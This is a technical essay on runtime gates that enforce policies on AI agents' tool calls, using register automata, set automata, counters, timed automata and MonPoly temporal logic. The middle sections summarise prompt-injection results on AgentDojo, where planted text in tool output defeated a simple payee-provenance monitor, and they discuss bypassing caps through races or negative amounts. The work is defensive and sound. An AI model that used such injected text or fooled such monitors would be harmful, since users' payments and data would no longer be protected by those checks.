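A gate needs only one bit per payee to record whether the agent has looked it up. For 20 known payees, 20 two-state automata can run side by side, as in the example of the ten theatres. But any gate that enforces the policy exactly needs at least one bit per payee in the worst case, because it has to distinguish all 2^n sets of payees the agent could have looked up, where n is the number of payees. Its memory must therefore be able to grow with n.

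### Why a fixed number of registers also fails

Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced register automata in 1994 to handle infinite alphabets. A register automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers, each of which is empty or holds one data value. In the deterministic version defined in *The single-use restriction for register automata and transducers over infinite alphabets* (Stefański, 2021), a transition can compare two registers, compare a register with the current value, save the current value, and copy, swap or clear registers. The automaton can test only whether values are equal.

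The reply rule needs one register, for the sender's address. A rule that limits the agent to three different payees per run needs three registers. The automaton saves each new payee in a register until all three are full, then blocks any payee not stored in one.

No fixed number of registers is enough for the lookup rule. Suppose the automaton has k registers and the agent's lookups return k + 1 different accounts. Then at least one of these accounts, a, is not in any register. Let b be an account that has not appeared in the run. It is not in any register either, because the automaton can only save values it has read.

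Exchanging a and b everywhere in the automaton's memory changes nothing, since neither is stored there. Stefański shows that the permitted operations treat all values alike, so permuting the values before a transition has the same effect as permuting them afterwards. `pay(a)` and `pay(b)` therefore lead to the same control state and get the same verdict. But the policy allows `pay(a)`, because a lookup returned a, and forbids `pay(b)`.

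Adding control states won't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how many there are. Adding registers only raises the number of accounts at which the gate fails, and a single long transaction history can exceed that number.

A gate with k registers could still enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing the agent to pay only the k accounts it found most recently. This gate would be sound, and a blocked agent could repeat the lookup and try again. That takes only one extra call if lookups return one account at a time, but if they return long lists, the account the agent needs may never be among the last k.

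### A small automaton for each payee

The gate can extend the 20 two-state automata to any number of payees by creating each automaton only when it is needed. This is parametric monitoring, which Ray attributes to Roşu and Chen (2012). The monitor splits the trace by data value and sends the events for each value to a separate copy of the same small automaton.

For the lookup rule, the gate keeps a table with one entry for each account that a lookup has returned. An account without an entry is in the start state, "not found". The event `found(p)` moves account p to the state "found", where it stays, and `pay(p)` runs only in that state. In the trace `found(A)`, `found(B)`, `pay(B)`, `pay(C)`, the first two events create entries for A and B. The gate then allows the payment to B and blocks the payment to C, because C has no entry.

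The table has no fixed size limit, but it stays small in practice. An international bank account number (IBAN) has at most 34 characters, so a thousand take up about 34 kilobytes. With a hash table, the time for each check hardly depends on the number of entries.

Checking the policy in advance also stays easy. The accounts don't affect each other, so a trace breaks the rule exactly when the events for at least one account break it. A program can therefore analyse the two-state machine for one account and apply the result to all accounts. Ray uses the same reduction to a single "witness" key for policies that keep a counter for each key.

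Treating each account independently also limits this method. The rule allowing at most three different payees depends on all the accounts together, so it needs shared state in addition to the table. Other rules relate two values, such as a rule that the agent may pay an account only if the directory lists it under the supplier named on an invoice. A table indexed only by account number doesn't contain enough information to enforce that rule.

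### Automata that carry sets

Banerjee, Chatterjee and Guha (2023), in *Set Augmented Finite Automata over Infinite Alphabets*, put the growing memory inside the automaton. Their machine has finitely many states and a fixed number of sets, each able to hold any finite number of data values. A transition tests whether the current value is in one chosen set and may then insert the value into a set, but no operation removes a value.

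One of their examples is the language of traces in which every value that occurs with `a` has already occurred with `b`. With `pay` for `a` and `found` for `b`, this is the lookup rule. A deterministic automaton with a single set accepts it. The automaton adds p to the set when it reads `found(p)` and checks whether p is in the set when it reads `pay(p)`. If p is missing, it moves to a dead state, which for a gate means blocking the call. The set contains the same accounts as the table in the previous method.

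Suppose the agent may also pay each payee at most once. An automaton can enforce this rule alone with one set, by adding each payee when the agent pays it and blocking any payee already in the set. But Banerjee and colleagues prove that no automaton of this kind can accept exactly the traces that satisfy both rules, however many sets it has.

Their proof adapts easily to payments. Suppose an automaton with k sets enforces both rules, and the agent looks up k + 1 accounts and then pays each one once. Every payment must test that its account is in some set, because an account that no lookup had returned could pass a test that checked only for absence from a set. There are k + 1 payments and only k sets, so two payments test the same set. Now suppose the later payment goes to the earlier payment's account instead. That account is also in the set, so the automaton accepts the altered trace, even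 though the agent has paid one account twice.

A gate can get around this simply by running the two one-set automata side by side and blocking a payment if either of them would. The theorem doesn't cover this arrangement because the pair tests the account against two sets in one step, while a transition of the original machine tests only one.

Several older models build the extra power into a single machine. A history-register automaton has both sets and registers, and its transitions can move the current value as well as depend on exactly which sets and registers hold it. It could handle the two rules with one set, by inserting an account when a lookup returns it and removing it when the agent pays. To stop a second lookup from making the account payable again, it would move the paid account to another set instead. A class memory automaton records, for each value, the state it was in when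 it last read that value. A class counting automaton keeps a counter for each value and compares it with constants. Banerjee and colleagues show that all three can accept everything that their set automata can, and more.

### The rule as a formula

Both the table and the set implement the policy without stating it in a form that is easy to review. First-order temporal logic combines temporal operators with quantifiers over data, such as "for every account". With ⧫ for "at this point or earlier", the lookup rule is

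G ∀p (pay(p) → ⧫ found(p))

Its metric form, MFOTL, adds time limits to the temporal operators. Kekatos uses MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL that David Basin and colleagues described in 2011. A rule writer gives MonPoly the formula for a violation:

pay(p) ∧ ¬⧫ found(p)

MonPoly then reports each value of p that makes the formula true. On its own, ¬⧫ found(p) is true of infinitely many accounts, since it holds for every account that no lookup has ever returned. When joined with `pay(p)`, it can be true only of the account in the current call. MonPoly accepts formulas whose structure guarantees finitely many answers in this way, which form the "safe-range" fragment of the logic.

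Evaluating the formula resembles a database query. The monitor takes the accounts in the current payment and removes those the agent has already found. In the trace `found(A)`, `found(B)`, `pay(B)`, `pay(C)`, the agent has found A and B before the first payment, so at `pay(B)` no accounts remain and there is no violation. At `pay(C)`, C remains, and the monitor reports it. A gate would run this check on each proposed call.

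The logic can also express the rule about suppliers:

G ∀p (pay(p) → ∃s (⧫ invoice(s) ∧ ⧫ listed(s, p)))

This rule allows a payment to p only if the agent has received an invoice from some supplier s and a lookup has listed p as an account of s. To check it, a monitor must record which suppliers have sent invoices and which supplier-account pairs lookups have listed, and combine the two at each payment. The rule is usefully stricter than the lookup rule because it blocks a payment to an account that appears in the transaction history but belongs to someone who has sent no invoice.

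MonPoly has to store as much as the policy requires. Without a time limit, "earlier" means at any time since the start, so a monitor can never discard an account the agent has found. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, because an agent rarely makes more than a few calls per second. In measurements by Kekatos, MonPoly processed between 52,000 and 179,000 events per second on a log of 357 events and about 800,000 per second on a log from AgentDojo, with peak memory of 8 to 14 megabytes. The slowest figure is for a formula that compares data values.

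A designer can also use monitors other than MonPoly. On the study's general approval rules, MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon and the independently developed DejaVu all reported the same 347 violations.

### What a program can still check in advance

The repairs differ little in what they store for this policy, but a lot in how well a program can analyse policies written for them. One basic check is whether a rule can ever fire, that is, whether any trace leads to the state in which it blocks a call. For a logic, the corresponding check is whether any trace satisfies a given formula.

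| Mechanism | Memory for the lookup rule | Can any trace reach a given state, or satisfy a given formula? |
|---|---|---|
| k registers | cannot enforce the rule exactly | NP-complete |
| Independent two-state machine per account | one state per account | a search of two states |
| Automaton with sets | all found accounts | NP-complete |
| Class counting automaton | one counter per account | EXPSPACE-complete |
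| Class memory automaton | one state per account | Ackermann-complete |
| First-order temporal logic | all found accounts | undecidable |

For an NP-complete question, every known algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest inputs, although solvers often do much better on typical ones. An EXPSPACE-complete question can require exponential memory. A program can always answer an Ackermann-complete question in principle, but the time needed can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Most of the automata entries come from results that Banerjee and colleagues prove or collect. These entries describe the whole class of machines, so the question may be much easier for a particular policy.

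Comparing two versions of a policy is harder. No program can decide in general whether a register automaton B accepts every trace that another register automaton A accepts, even if B has only two registers. This result relies on nondeterminism, which lets an automaton choose between several transitions for the same event. If B is deterministic, the question can be decided using polynomial memory. Barloy and Clemente (2021) review these results in *Bidimensional linear recursive sequences and universality of unambiguous register automata*.

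Determinism also matters for automata with sets. No program can decide in general whether a nondeterministic one accepts every trace, even if it has only one set. For a deterministic one, a program can check this by swapping the accepting and non-accepting states and testing whether the result accepts any trace. A program can also compare two deterministic policies by translating them into class counting automata, which support intersection, though this may take a lot of computation. A gate's policy will normally be deterministic because the gate has to give one definite verdict on each call.

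*Safety Alternating Automata on Data Words* (Lazić, 2008) studies a temporal logic that can store one data value and compare it with later ones. If formulas describe only safety properties and use only operators about the future, a program can decide whether some infinite trace satisfies a given formula. But this restricted logic can't express the rule that "every b is preceded by an a with the same datum", and the lookup rule has that form. A formula can store an account when a lookup returns it and restrict later payments to that account, but it can't check, for each payment, that an earlier lookup returned the payee's account. Adding operators about the past or a second stored value makes it undecidable whether a formula can be satisfied.

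Quantifiers lead to the same problem. Piórkowski (2026), in *Scoped MSO, Register Automata, and Expressions*, notes that first-order logic over traces with data is undecidable once formulas can use three variables and compare values for equality. Such formulas can describe grids, which can encode the computations of a Turing machine. Piórkowski also remarks that no single class of languages has the same role for infinite alphabets as the regular languages have for finite ones. This is why there are so many competing machines.

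MonPoly can still check a trace, because evaluating a formula on events that have already happened is much easier than deciding what could happen on all possible traces. But the designer loses a general tool that can always find contradictory rules or prove that a revised policy is no weaker than the old one. This hardly matters for the lookup rule by itself, which anyone can analyse by hand, but it matters more for a policy with many rules that share data.

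### How the payee rule performed on recorded runs

Kekatos tested a version of the lookup rule on AgentDojo runs that others had recorded. The monitor flagged a transfer if the payee had not appeared earlier in the run as a sender or recipient in account data. For comparison, a broader rule flagged every financial action without prior approval. The recorded runs contain no approvals, so this rule flagged every financial action. A similar pair of rules covered email in AgentDojo's workspace environment, where a recipient counted as known if an earlier tool result had listed the address, for instance as a contact or meeting participant.

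The benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which a monitor reports a violation. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Environment | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Blunt | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | Payee must be known | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace | Blunt | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | Recipient must be known | 39.2% | 10.9% |

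In both environments, checking provenance removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the detections. This raised the ratio of the detection rate to the benign firing rate, which is 1 for a rule that fires equally often on successful attacks and harmless runs. The payee check raised the ratio from 1.80 to 2.92 in banking, and the recipient check raised it from 2.79 to 3.61 in the workspace.

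However, the samples of harmless runs are small. In banking, the drop from 44.0% to 24.0% is a change from 11 runs to 6 out of 25, and the 95% confidence interval for the new rate is 11.5% to 43.4%. In the workspace, the count fell from 7 runs to 5 out of 46. The detection figures are more precise because they come from 576 successful attacks in banking and 518 in the workspace. The payee check missed 53 attacks that the blunt rule had flagged, and the recipient check missed 17.

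To get a larger sample, Kekatos pooled the harmless runs of all the models in AgentDojo's release, including some that ran with a defence. The payee check removed the alarm in 75 of 700 banking runs, and the recipient check removed it in 37 of 1,376 workspace runs. Neither check added an alarm. An exact McNemar test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, gave p-values of 5.3 × 10⁻²³ for the payee check and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the recipient check.

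These p-values are less impressive than they look, because the test assumes that changes in both directions are equally likely if the rules are equally good. But the provenance rule is the blunt rule with an extra condition, so it can only remove alarms, and any 75 changes would have split 75 to 0. The sizes of the reductions are more informative. The false alarm rate fell by 10.7 percentage points in banking and 2.7 in the workspace. The reduction in banking was fairly consistent across models. Of 22 models without a defence, 20 had fewer false alarms with the payee check and two had the same number, with a median reduction of 8 percentage points. However, the runs repeat the same small set of tasks for each model, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of banking work.

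The gain is also smaller when other rules remain in force, because a harmless run may still set off one of them. With the two provenance checks included in the study's full set of five general rules, the share of harmless banking and workspace runs that set off a rule fell from 40.8% to 32.4%, while detection fell from 80.6% to 79.6%.

The results also depended on how the researchers mapped calls to kinds of action. Their program classified tools by words in their names, and at first it treated `get_most_recent_transactions` as a financial action because the name contains "transaction". Reading the transaction history therefore triggered the financial rule, which hid the benefit of checking the payee. The benefit appeared only after they excluded tools that just read data. They made this correction after noticing the error, and they report the figures from before and after it.

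A benign firing rate of 24% would be too high for a gate that simply blocks. Some of the false alarms probably come from the policy itself, because a user may want to pay a new supplier whose account number appears only on the first invoice, and the lookup rule forbids this. Kekatos proposes requiring the agent to get explicit confirmation before it pays a new payee, but couldn't test this on the recorded runs. The study only replayed finished runs, so it also doesn't show how often a blocked agent would have found another way to complete the task, or how an attacker would have responded.

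### Tying a value to the lookup that returned it

All of these mechanisms depend on `found(p)` being true when the gate reads it. In Kekatos's experiments, text planted in the material the agent reads defeated the simple provenance check in almost every run the check would otherwise have flagged. Using a different automaton or logic would not solve this problem, because it would still process a false event correctly according to its rules.

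Trusting only tool results is not a sufficient answer, since injected text also reaches the agent through tool results. The repair that Kekatos tested requires a link between a value and a particular request. An account counts as known only if it comes from the response to a lookup that the agent itself issued:

known(p) ↔ ⧫ (lookup(t) ∧ X result(t, p))

Here t identifies one lookup. The formula is true if the agent issued lookup t earlier and the next event was the result of t and contained p. Text that only looks like a lookup result has no matching request, so it can't make an account known.

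A live gate is well placed to apply this test because it can record each lookup's identifier and wait for the response. This takes little extra memory, since the gate can delete the identifier when the response arrives. If an agent issues several lookups at once, a result may not be the next event after its lookup, so the gate has to match results to lookups by identifier instead of position.

With this stricter definition, none of the planted text that Kekatos tried got past the check. On the original runs, the monitor still flagged 403 of the 576 successful banking attacks and 203 of the 518 in the workspace, with the same 6 and 5 false alarms. The two definitions gave different results only when someone attacked the monitor itself, so a benchmark whose attacks target only the model would give both the same score.

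The repair has only been shown to work against the kinds of planted text in the experiment. Kekatos says it would not stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or one who has compromised the tool that answers it. The link proves only which request produced a value, so the value can still be wrong if the data behind the tool is wrong.

The designer also has to decide which calls count as lookups. The agent called `read_inbox` too, and in the attacked run that call returned the attacker's account number. The rule separates the two banking runs only if `get_transactions` counts as a lookup and `read_inbox` does not. The designer has to make this decision for each field of each tool's output, because even in a transaction history, the bank records the counterparty's account number but an outsider may have written a payment's description.

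Xiao and colleagues tested a gate on AgentDojo with nearly the opposite policy: it treated a target's appearance in a tool's output as a reason for suspicion. The gate doesn't need a trusted lookup, but it needs another source for its list of legitimate targets. The approach in Kekatos takes that list from the user's own records, so it is only as reliable as those records.

Even with reliable provenance, the lookup rule restricts only whom the agent may pay. It doesn't limit how much the agent pays or how often, so an injected instruction could make it pay a genuine supplier far too much, or pay the same invoice many times.

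## A daily spending cap for each recipient

A spending cap limits some of the harm that the lookup rule allows. Ray uses the example of an assistant that sends email and money, and one of its policies is that no recipient may receive more than an amount c in a day. An injected instruction can still redirect a payment, but the attacker's account can receive at most c that day. The policy is a safety property because no later call can undo a transfer that went over the cap.

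### How many states a cap needs

A finite automaton can enforce a cap of 1,000 dollars for one recipient over one day by using its state to record how many cents the recipient has received so far. That total is a whole number from 0 to 100,000, so the automaton has 100,001 live states. No smaller automaton can enforce the cap, because histories with different totals need different states. If the recipient has received s cents in one history and t cents in another, with s less than t, a further transfer of 100,000 − s cents brings the total exactly to the cap after the first history and exceeds it after the second.

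The alphabet is also finite, since all amounts above the cap can share one symbol. But the transition table needs an entry for each pair of total and amount, so it has about ten billion entries, even though the rule itself can be written in one line.

With ten known recipients, a single automaton needs a state for every combination of the ten totals, or 100,001¹⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁰ states. This is the same state explosion as with the ten theatres. Ten separate automata, one for each recipient, again avoid it, with about a million states in total.

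If the agent may pay anyone, no finite automaton can enforce the cap, because it would need 100,001^n states for n recipients, and n has no limit. Adding a fixed number of registers doesn't help, because the gate has to store a total for every recipient the agent has paid that day. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) also remarks that machines of this kind typically can't count.

A finite automaton cannot enforce the similar rule that refunds to a customer may never exceed the customer's payments, even with only one customer. This rule has the same form as the theatre rule, with money in place of seats. The daily cap limits the number that the gate has to store, but here that number can grow indefinitely because the customer's payments have no limit.

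### A counter for each recipient and day

Ray's machine for such policies is a keyed-counter register automaton. It has finitely many control states, a fixed number of registers and a separate counter for every key, where a key is a value or a combination of values from the call. Counters start at 0. The automaton may also have a fixed number of global counters. A transition can test the current call's data, the registers and the counters, and then update the registers and counters. Some states are bad and can't be left, so the gate blocks every call that would lead to one. There are infinitely many possible keys, but after any finite trace only finitely many counters are nonzero, and the gate stores only those.

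For the daily cap, the key is the pair of recipient and day. When the agent proposes to transfer v to recipient k on day w, the gate tests

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c

and adds v to the counter if the test succeeds. With a cap of 1,000 dollars, a short trace runs as follows.

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Test | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to A, Monday | 0 | 600 ≤ 1,000 | allow | 600 |
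| 900 to B, Monday | 0 | 900 ≤ 1,000 | allow | 900 |
| 500 to A, Monday | 600 | 1,100 > 1,000 | block | 600 |
| 400 to A, Monday | 600 | 1,000 ≤ 1,000 | allow | 1,000 |
| 500 to A, Tuesday | 0 | 500 ≤ 1,000 | allow | 500 |

The blocked transfer leaves A's counter at 600 because no money moved, so the smaller transfer after it is still within the cap. On Tuesday, A has a new key with a counter of 0, so the automaton never has to reset a counter.

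In Ray's design, a trusted piece of code supplies the day for each call by reading the clock, dividing the time by the length of a day and rounding down. The model must not supply the day, because Ray's automaton treats days as labels with no order, so a manipulated model could invent a new day for every transfer and get a new allowance each time. An attacker with five accounts would also have five allowances. A second counter with only the day as its key would cap the daily total across all recipients.

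Fixed days also let the agent send 1,000 dollars to the same account at one minute to midnight and another 1,000 two minutes later. Capping the total over the last 24 hours prevents this. Payments then have to drop out of the total as they age, so a counter that only grows isn't enough, and the gate must store the time and amount of each recent payment. Temporal logic can express this rule if it has sums. Hublet, Lima and colleagues built EnfGuard, which enforces policies in MFOTL extended with such aggregations, whereas MonPoly in the payee experiments only reported violations.

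### Which policies a gate can enforce exactly

Ray's first theorem characterises the policies within reach of a gate built this way. It fixes a list of yes/no predicates that the gate may query, such as whether the user has approved a recipient, and assumes that the answers are correct. It also requires the gate to be both sound and transparent. Finally, it sets aside empty policies, which allow no trace at all. The theorem then states that a gate can enforce a policy if and only if

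- the policy is a safety property, and
- an automaton of the same kind, with the same predicates, recognises the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite traces that contain no violation yet.

The daily cap meets both conditions, but the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed fails the first. A safety property can still fail the second if detecting its violations requires more than the machine can do with its registers, counters and tests.

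To prove one direction, we construct a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly the calls that would lead to a bad state. For the other direction, we take any gate that enforces the policy, feed it a finite trace, and reject the trace as soon as the gate interferes. A transparent gate lets every good prefix through, and a sound gate interferes at the first violation, so the gate itself recognises the good prefixes. A gate's memory and tests therefore determine which policies it can enforce, and more sophisticated blocking logic can't add to them. Allowing the gate to replace a call with another doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies either.

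The paper is a single-author preprint, and the proof in its supplement has a slip in the argument that an enforceable policy must be a safety property. Ray takes a policy that isn't a safety property and picks an infinite trace that violates it, though every finite prefix of that trace can be extended to an allowed trace. A transparent gate must allow this trace call by call. Ray concludes that the gate is unsound because it let a bad prefix through, but Ray chose the trace so that it has no bad prefix.

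The problem is the paper's definition of soundness, which requires only that the gate never let a bad prefix through. The confirmation rule has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would count as enforcing it, and the theorem would be false. Adding the requirement that every infinite run the gate allows belongs to the policy fixes this. The contradiction then follows immediately, and the rest of the proof stands. For safety properties, the two definitions agree on infinite runs, so the change does not affect the daily cap. There was little reason to doubt the conclusion, because it adapts Schneider's result to gates that block single calls.

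Ray also considers gates that are arbitrary programs instead of automata. Such a gate can enforce any nonempty safety property for which some program can decide whether a finite trace is still good. This class is much larger, but a designer who uses it may no longer be able to check the policy in advance.

### When no program can tell whether a rule ever fires

If a policy language has two counters that can go up and down, and its rules can test them for zero, no algorithm can determine for every policy whether a given rule can ever fire.

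The proof uses Minsky machines, which are programs whose only memory is two counters. Each line of such a program does one of three things:

- add 1 to a counter and go to a given line
- if a counter is 0, go to one line, and otherwise subtract 1 and go to another
- halt.

Two counters are enough for a Minsky machine to carry out any computation, given enough time. One counter can hold several numbers at once, for example by storing a, b and c as 2^a · 3^b · 5^c, while the other provides scratch space for multiplying and dividing. So no program can decide, for every Minsky machine, whether it eventually halts.

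Ray turns each Minsky machine into a policy. The policy automaton has one state for each line of the program, and a call named `tick` executes the current line. The halt line is the bad state. A second call, `safe`, moves the automaton to a state where everything is allowed forever, so the policy always permits something. If an agent keeps calling `tick`, the automaton reproduces the machine's run and reaches the bad state if and only if the machine halts. A program that could tell whether any given policy can ever fire could therefore tell whether any given Minsky machine halts, which is impossible.

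For example, suppose a machine searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts when it finds one. The corresponding rule can fire only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A designer who adopts a language that can express such rules has no guarantee that the checker will return an answer. Nobody would write this rule for a payment assistant, though, and a program may well be able to analyse the policies people do write.

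Although the Goldbach policy is hard to analyze in advance, its gate would still be trivial to run, since each `tick` takes one addition or subtraction and perhaps a test for zero.

A finite automaton with only one such counter doesn't have this problem. It is a simple form of pushdown automaton, and a program can decide which states a pushdown automaton can reach.

### A restricted language that a program can analyse

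Ray's third theorem gives restrictions that make it decidable again whether the rules can ever fire. Counters may only grow, by a fixed amount or by an amount taken from the call. Each test may compare one counter, or a counter plus the current amount, with a constant written in the policy. A rule with per-key counters may use only the counters and state that belong to the key in the current call. Separate rules may not read each other's state, and the gate blocks a call if any of them would. Under these restrictions, the question is in PSPACE, so a program can answer it using memory polynomial in the length of the policy.

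The first step in the proof replaces unlimited counters with bounded ones. Suppose the largest constant in any test of a counter is 100,000. Once the counter exceeds 100,000, it stays above 100,000, so its exact value no longer affects the result of any test. The analysis can treat all these larger values as one, which leaves 100,002 values. It can group transfer amounts in the same way, since all transfers above the largest constant have the same effect. If one amount feeds several counters, the analysis has to use the same value for all of them. Otherwise it might treat a single transfer as 10 dollars for one limit and 5,000 for another, and report a violation that can't happen.

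The second step removes all recipients but one, as in the analysis of the lookup rule. If A is the first recipient whose total goes over the cap, the analysis can delete every call that names another recipient, because those calls do not affect A's counter. For the daily cap, each pair of recipient and day counts as a separate recipient.

Together, these steps turn an infinite machine into a finite one with 100,002 counter values. The ban on comparing counters is essential. If a rule could compare two growing counters, a designer could use one to count additions and the other to count subtractions. Their difference would behave like a counter that goes up and down, and a rule could test whether it is zero by checking whether the two counters are equal. Four growing counters would be enough to imitate a Minsky machine.

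The proofs of this theorem and the undecidability result are correct without the kind of repair that the first theorem needs. But a program with bounded memory can still take a very long time to run. A six-digit cap has around 100,000 counter values, and every extra digit multiplies this number by ten. Adding global counters multiplies the number of combinations further, so ten global quotas of 1,000 each give 1,002¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. The program can search these without storing them all, but in the worst case the search won't finish in any useful time.

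The check can also miss a common mistake, a rule that other rules make redundant. Suppose a designer caps transfers at 1,000 dollars per recipient per day, and also limits each transfer to 50 dollars and each recipient to ten transfers a day. No recipient can then receive more than 500 dollars a day, so the cap never blocks anything. But separate rules can't depend on one another, so the proof covers each one alone, and without the other limits a single transfer of 1,001 dollars would trigger the cap. To find the redundancy, the designer has to write all three limits as one small machine per recipient, in which a transfer that breaks either of the smaller limits leaves the counters unchanged. The restrictions allow this, and the combined machine has only about a million configurations.

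### The limits inside and outside the restrictions

Finite automata can enforce many ordinary limits. Ray constructs automata that require authentication before access, forbid sending after revocation, cap spending per recipient, limit the number of calls per period, and enforce a fixed set of global quotas. Companies already use rules of this kind. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for an organisation's requests to language models, where each rule acts when a user's spending crosses a threshold within a time window. A sample rule emails a warning at 90% of a monthly allowance, then blocks further requests and sends a second email at 100%. Both thresholds are constants, and the total only grows within the month.

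That gateway also turns new rules on by default, because a cap that someone forgot to enable has no effect and gives no warning. No analysis of the policy text would find the reason such a cap never fires.

Other limits fall outside:

- The refund rule compares a customer's refunds with the same customer's payments, so it needs a comparison between two counters or one counter that can go down.
- A cap that differs by recipient, with the amount stored in a contract or a customer record, compares a counter with data instead of a constant.
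- A cap that restores the allowance when a recipient returns the money needs subtraction.
- The 24-hour rolling cap needs payments to expire.

A gate can enforce all of these, and a rule that falls outside Ray's restrictions may still be possible to analyse. The refund rule, for example, needs only one up-and-down counter per customer, and customers don't affect each other, so a program can again examine a single customer using the methods for automata with one counter.

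### What it takes to run the gate

The daily cap requires one lookup, one addition and one comparison per transfer. In Ray's version, the gate keeps its counters in a sorted dictionary, where the number of comparisons per lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of stored keys. Each entry stores the account number, the day and a 17-bit total, so the dictionary is only slightly larger than the table for the lookup rule. The gate can delete the entries at midnight if its clock never runs backwards.

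The counter also has to be right when the gate reads it. Suppose two agents share a cap of 1,000 dollars, the counter stands at 600, and both propose a transfer of 400 to the same recipient at the same moment. If both gates read the counter before either updates it, both transfers go through and the recipient gets 1,400 dollars. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this kind of race with parallel agents that shared a budget for model use. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but in none of the 30 runs with a lock, which makes the check and the update a single step. A four-line Python counter also kept a single agent within its budget in every run, so the simple version is adequate when nothing runs in parallel.

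The gate also needs to count payments that have been issued but not yet received. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) reserves the full limit of a payment before issuing it, because a gate that records spending only when a receipt arrives would miss those payments. If a reserved payment fails, a gate within Ray's restrictions can't release the reservation, since its counters never go down. It would have to treat the cap as a limit on payments issued, which is slightly stricter than a limit on money received.

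If the payment tool accepted a transfer of −500 dollars and the gate added it to the counter, the agent would gain 500 dollars of allowance, and it could repeat this to get around the cap entirely. The payment system for agents described in *APEX* (2026) guarantees that total spending stays within the budget, assuming that no cost is negative and that the system checks each payment before it settles. Ray's restrictions also allow only nonnegative amounts, so the code that reads the tool call has to reject anything else before it reaches the automaton.

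A transfer call includes its amount, but the cost of a request to a language model depends on the length of the answer, so a gate that caps such costs must reserve an estimate. Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. If the gate kept the whole reservation, it would block requests long before the money ran out, so Khan's library returns the unspent part after each call, which again requires subtraction.

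Ray's experiments concern gates that rely on a language model's judgement and don't test the theorems about enforcement and analysis. Ray supports the analysis theorem with a script that compares the full and simplified machines on small cases, with caps up to three and traces up to five calls. Ray calls this a regression check and does not claim a machine-checked proof. Ray doesn't measure how long the analysis takes on a realistic set of rules, or how many legitimate payments a daily cap would block.

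The existing collections of agent traces can't supply the second figure because they have no timestamps to show which transfers fell on the same day. Kekatos could therefore test a rate limit only on logs written for the purpose, using a rule that prohibited a third command to a device within six hours. MonPoly reported a violation when the third command came inside that window and none when the commands were more than six hours apart. This confirms that the logic can express the rule and that the monitor evaluates it correctly, but the logs contain no real agent's behaviour.

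## An approval that must come first and may expire

A spending cap doesn't protect against actions that do all their damage the first time. A common policy for these is to require approval before a destructive action. A related rule makes permission expire. For example, an agent may export a customer's data only if the customer consented in the last 24 hours. Both rules are safety properties, and a gate can enforce them because each violation is a call that the gate can block.

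### One object or any number

Suppose the agent can delete only one thing, such as a test database. The gate then needs only two states, "not approved" and "approved", and it blocks `delete` in the first.

When an agent manages files, an approval to delete `old-logs.txt` shouldn't cover `contract.docx`. Every `delete(o)` must therefore follow an `approve(o)` for the same file. This rule has the same form as the payee lookup rule, so a finite automaton needs 2^n states for n files, and none is large enough if new files can appear during the run. A table with a two-state machine for each file fixes this, as it did for payees.

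Many products avoid the problem by asking about each call separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of the 15 systems it compares ask the user about every command or external request. Since each approval covers only one call, the gate doesn't need to remember past approvals. It does need to remember them when they carry over to later calls. If an approval covers a whole tool, a finite automaton is enough because the list of tools is fixed, but approving one deletion then lets the agent delete any file.

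The rule as stated also lets one approval cover any number of actions on the same object. That hardly matters for deleting a file, but it would let an agent pay a landlord repeatedly on a single approval. Approvals become single-use if the machine for each object returns to "not approved" once the action runs.

### Consent that lasts a day

For one customer, a finite automaton can enforce the 24-hour rule if time is measured in whole minutes. The gate reads an extra symbol, `tick`, once a minute, and its state is the number of minutes of consent remaining. `consent` sets this number to 1,440, each `tick` lowers it by one until it reaches 0, and `export` runs only if it is above 0. This takes 1,441 states, and as with the spending totals, no smaller automaton works, because each number of remaining minutes needs its own state.

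Alur and Dill describe this use of ticks in *A theory of timed automata* (1994) and point out that it represents time only approximately. If the customer consents 50 seconds into a minute, the first tick comes 10 seconds later, so the consent lapses 50 seconds early. The error is harmless for this rule. One-second ticks would reduce it but would require 86,401 states.

A timed automaton expresses the rule more directly. It is a finite automaton with a fixed number of clocks, which hold real numbers and all run at the same speed. A transition can reset a clock to 0, and it can require a clock to be above or below a constant. For the consent rule, `consent` resets a clock x, and `export` requires x to be at most 24 hours. The automaton still needs two states to record whether the customer has ever consented.

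Alur, Fix and Henzinger (1999), in *Event-clock automata*, describe a restricted version that suits this rule even better. In their event-recording automata, each kind of event has a clock that holds the time since that event last occurred and is undefined before the first occurrence. Any comparison with an undefined clock is false, so the consent rule needs just one state.

A clock can take infinitely many values, but Alur and Dill group them into finitely many classes and show that a program can decide, using polynomial memory, whether a timed automaton accepts any trace. A designer can therefore check whether a timed rule can ever fire. Comparing two policies is undecidable for nondeterministic timed automata but decidable for deterministic ones. It is also decidable for event-recording automata, because each has a deterministic equivalent.

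A fixed number of clocks runs out when there are many customers, just as a fixed number of registers does. First-order temporal logic in its metric form handles any number of them:

G ∀o (export(o) → ⧫[0,24h] consent(o))

Here o is the customer's record, and the window limits "at this point or earlier" to the last 24 hours. A gate can implement the formula with a table of the latest consent for each record. The time limit saves memory because the gate can delete a consent after 24 hours, whereas it must keep an approval that has no time limit until the run ends.

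Metric operators can also refer to the future. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example of a rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. The MonPoly monitor accepts this rule and reports a violation only after the six days have passed. As with payment confirmations, a gate can enforce only a stricter rule, in this case that approval must come before publication.

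### Approvals that end for other reasons

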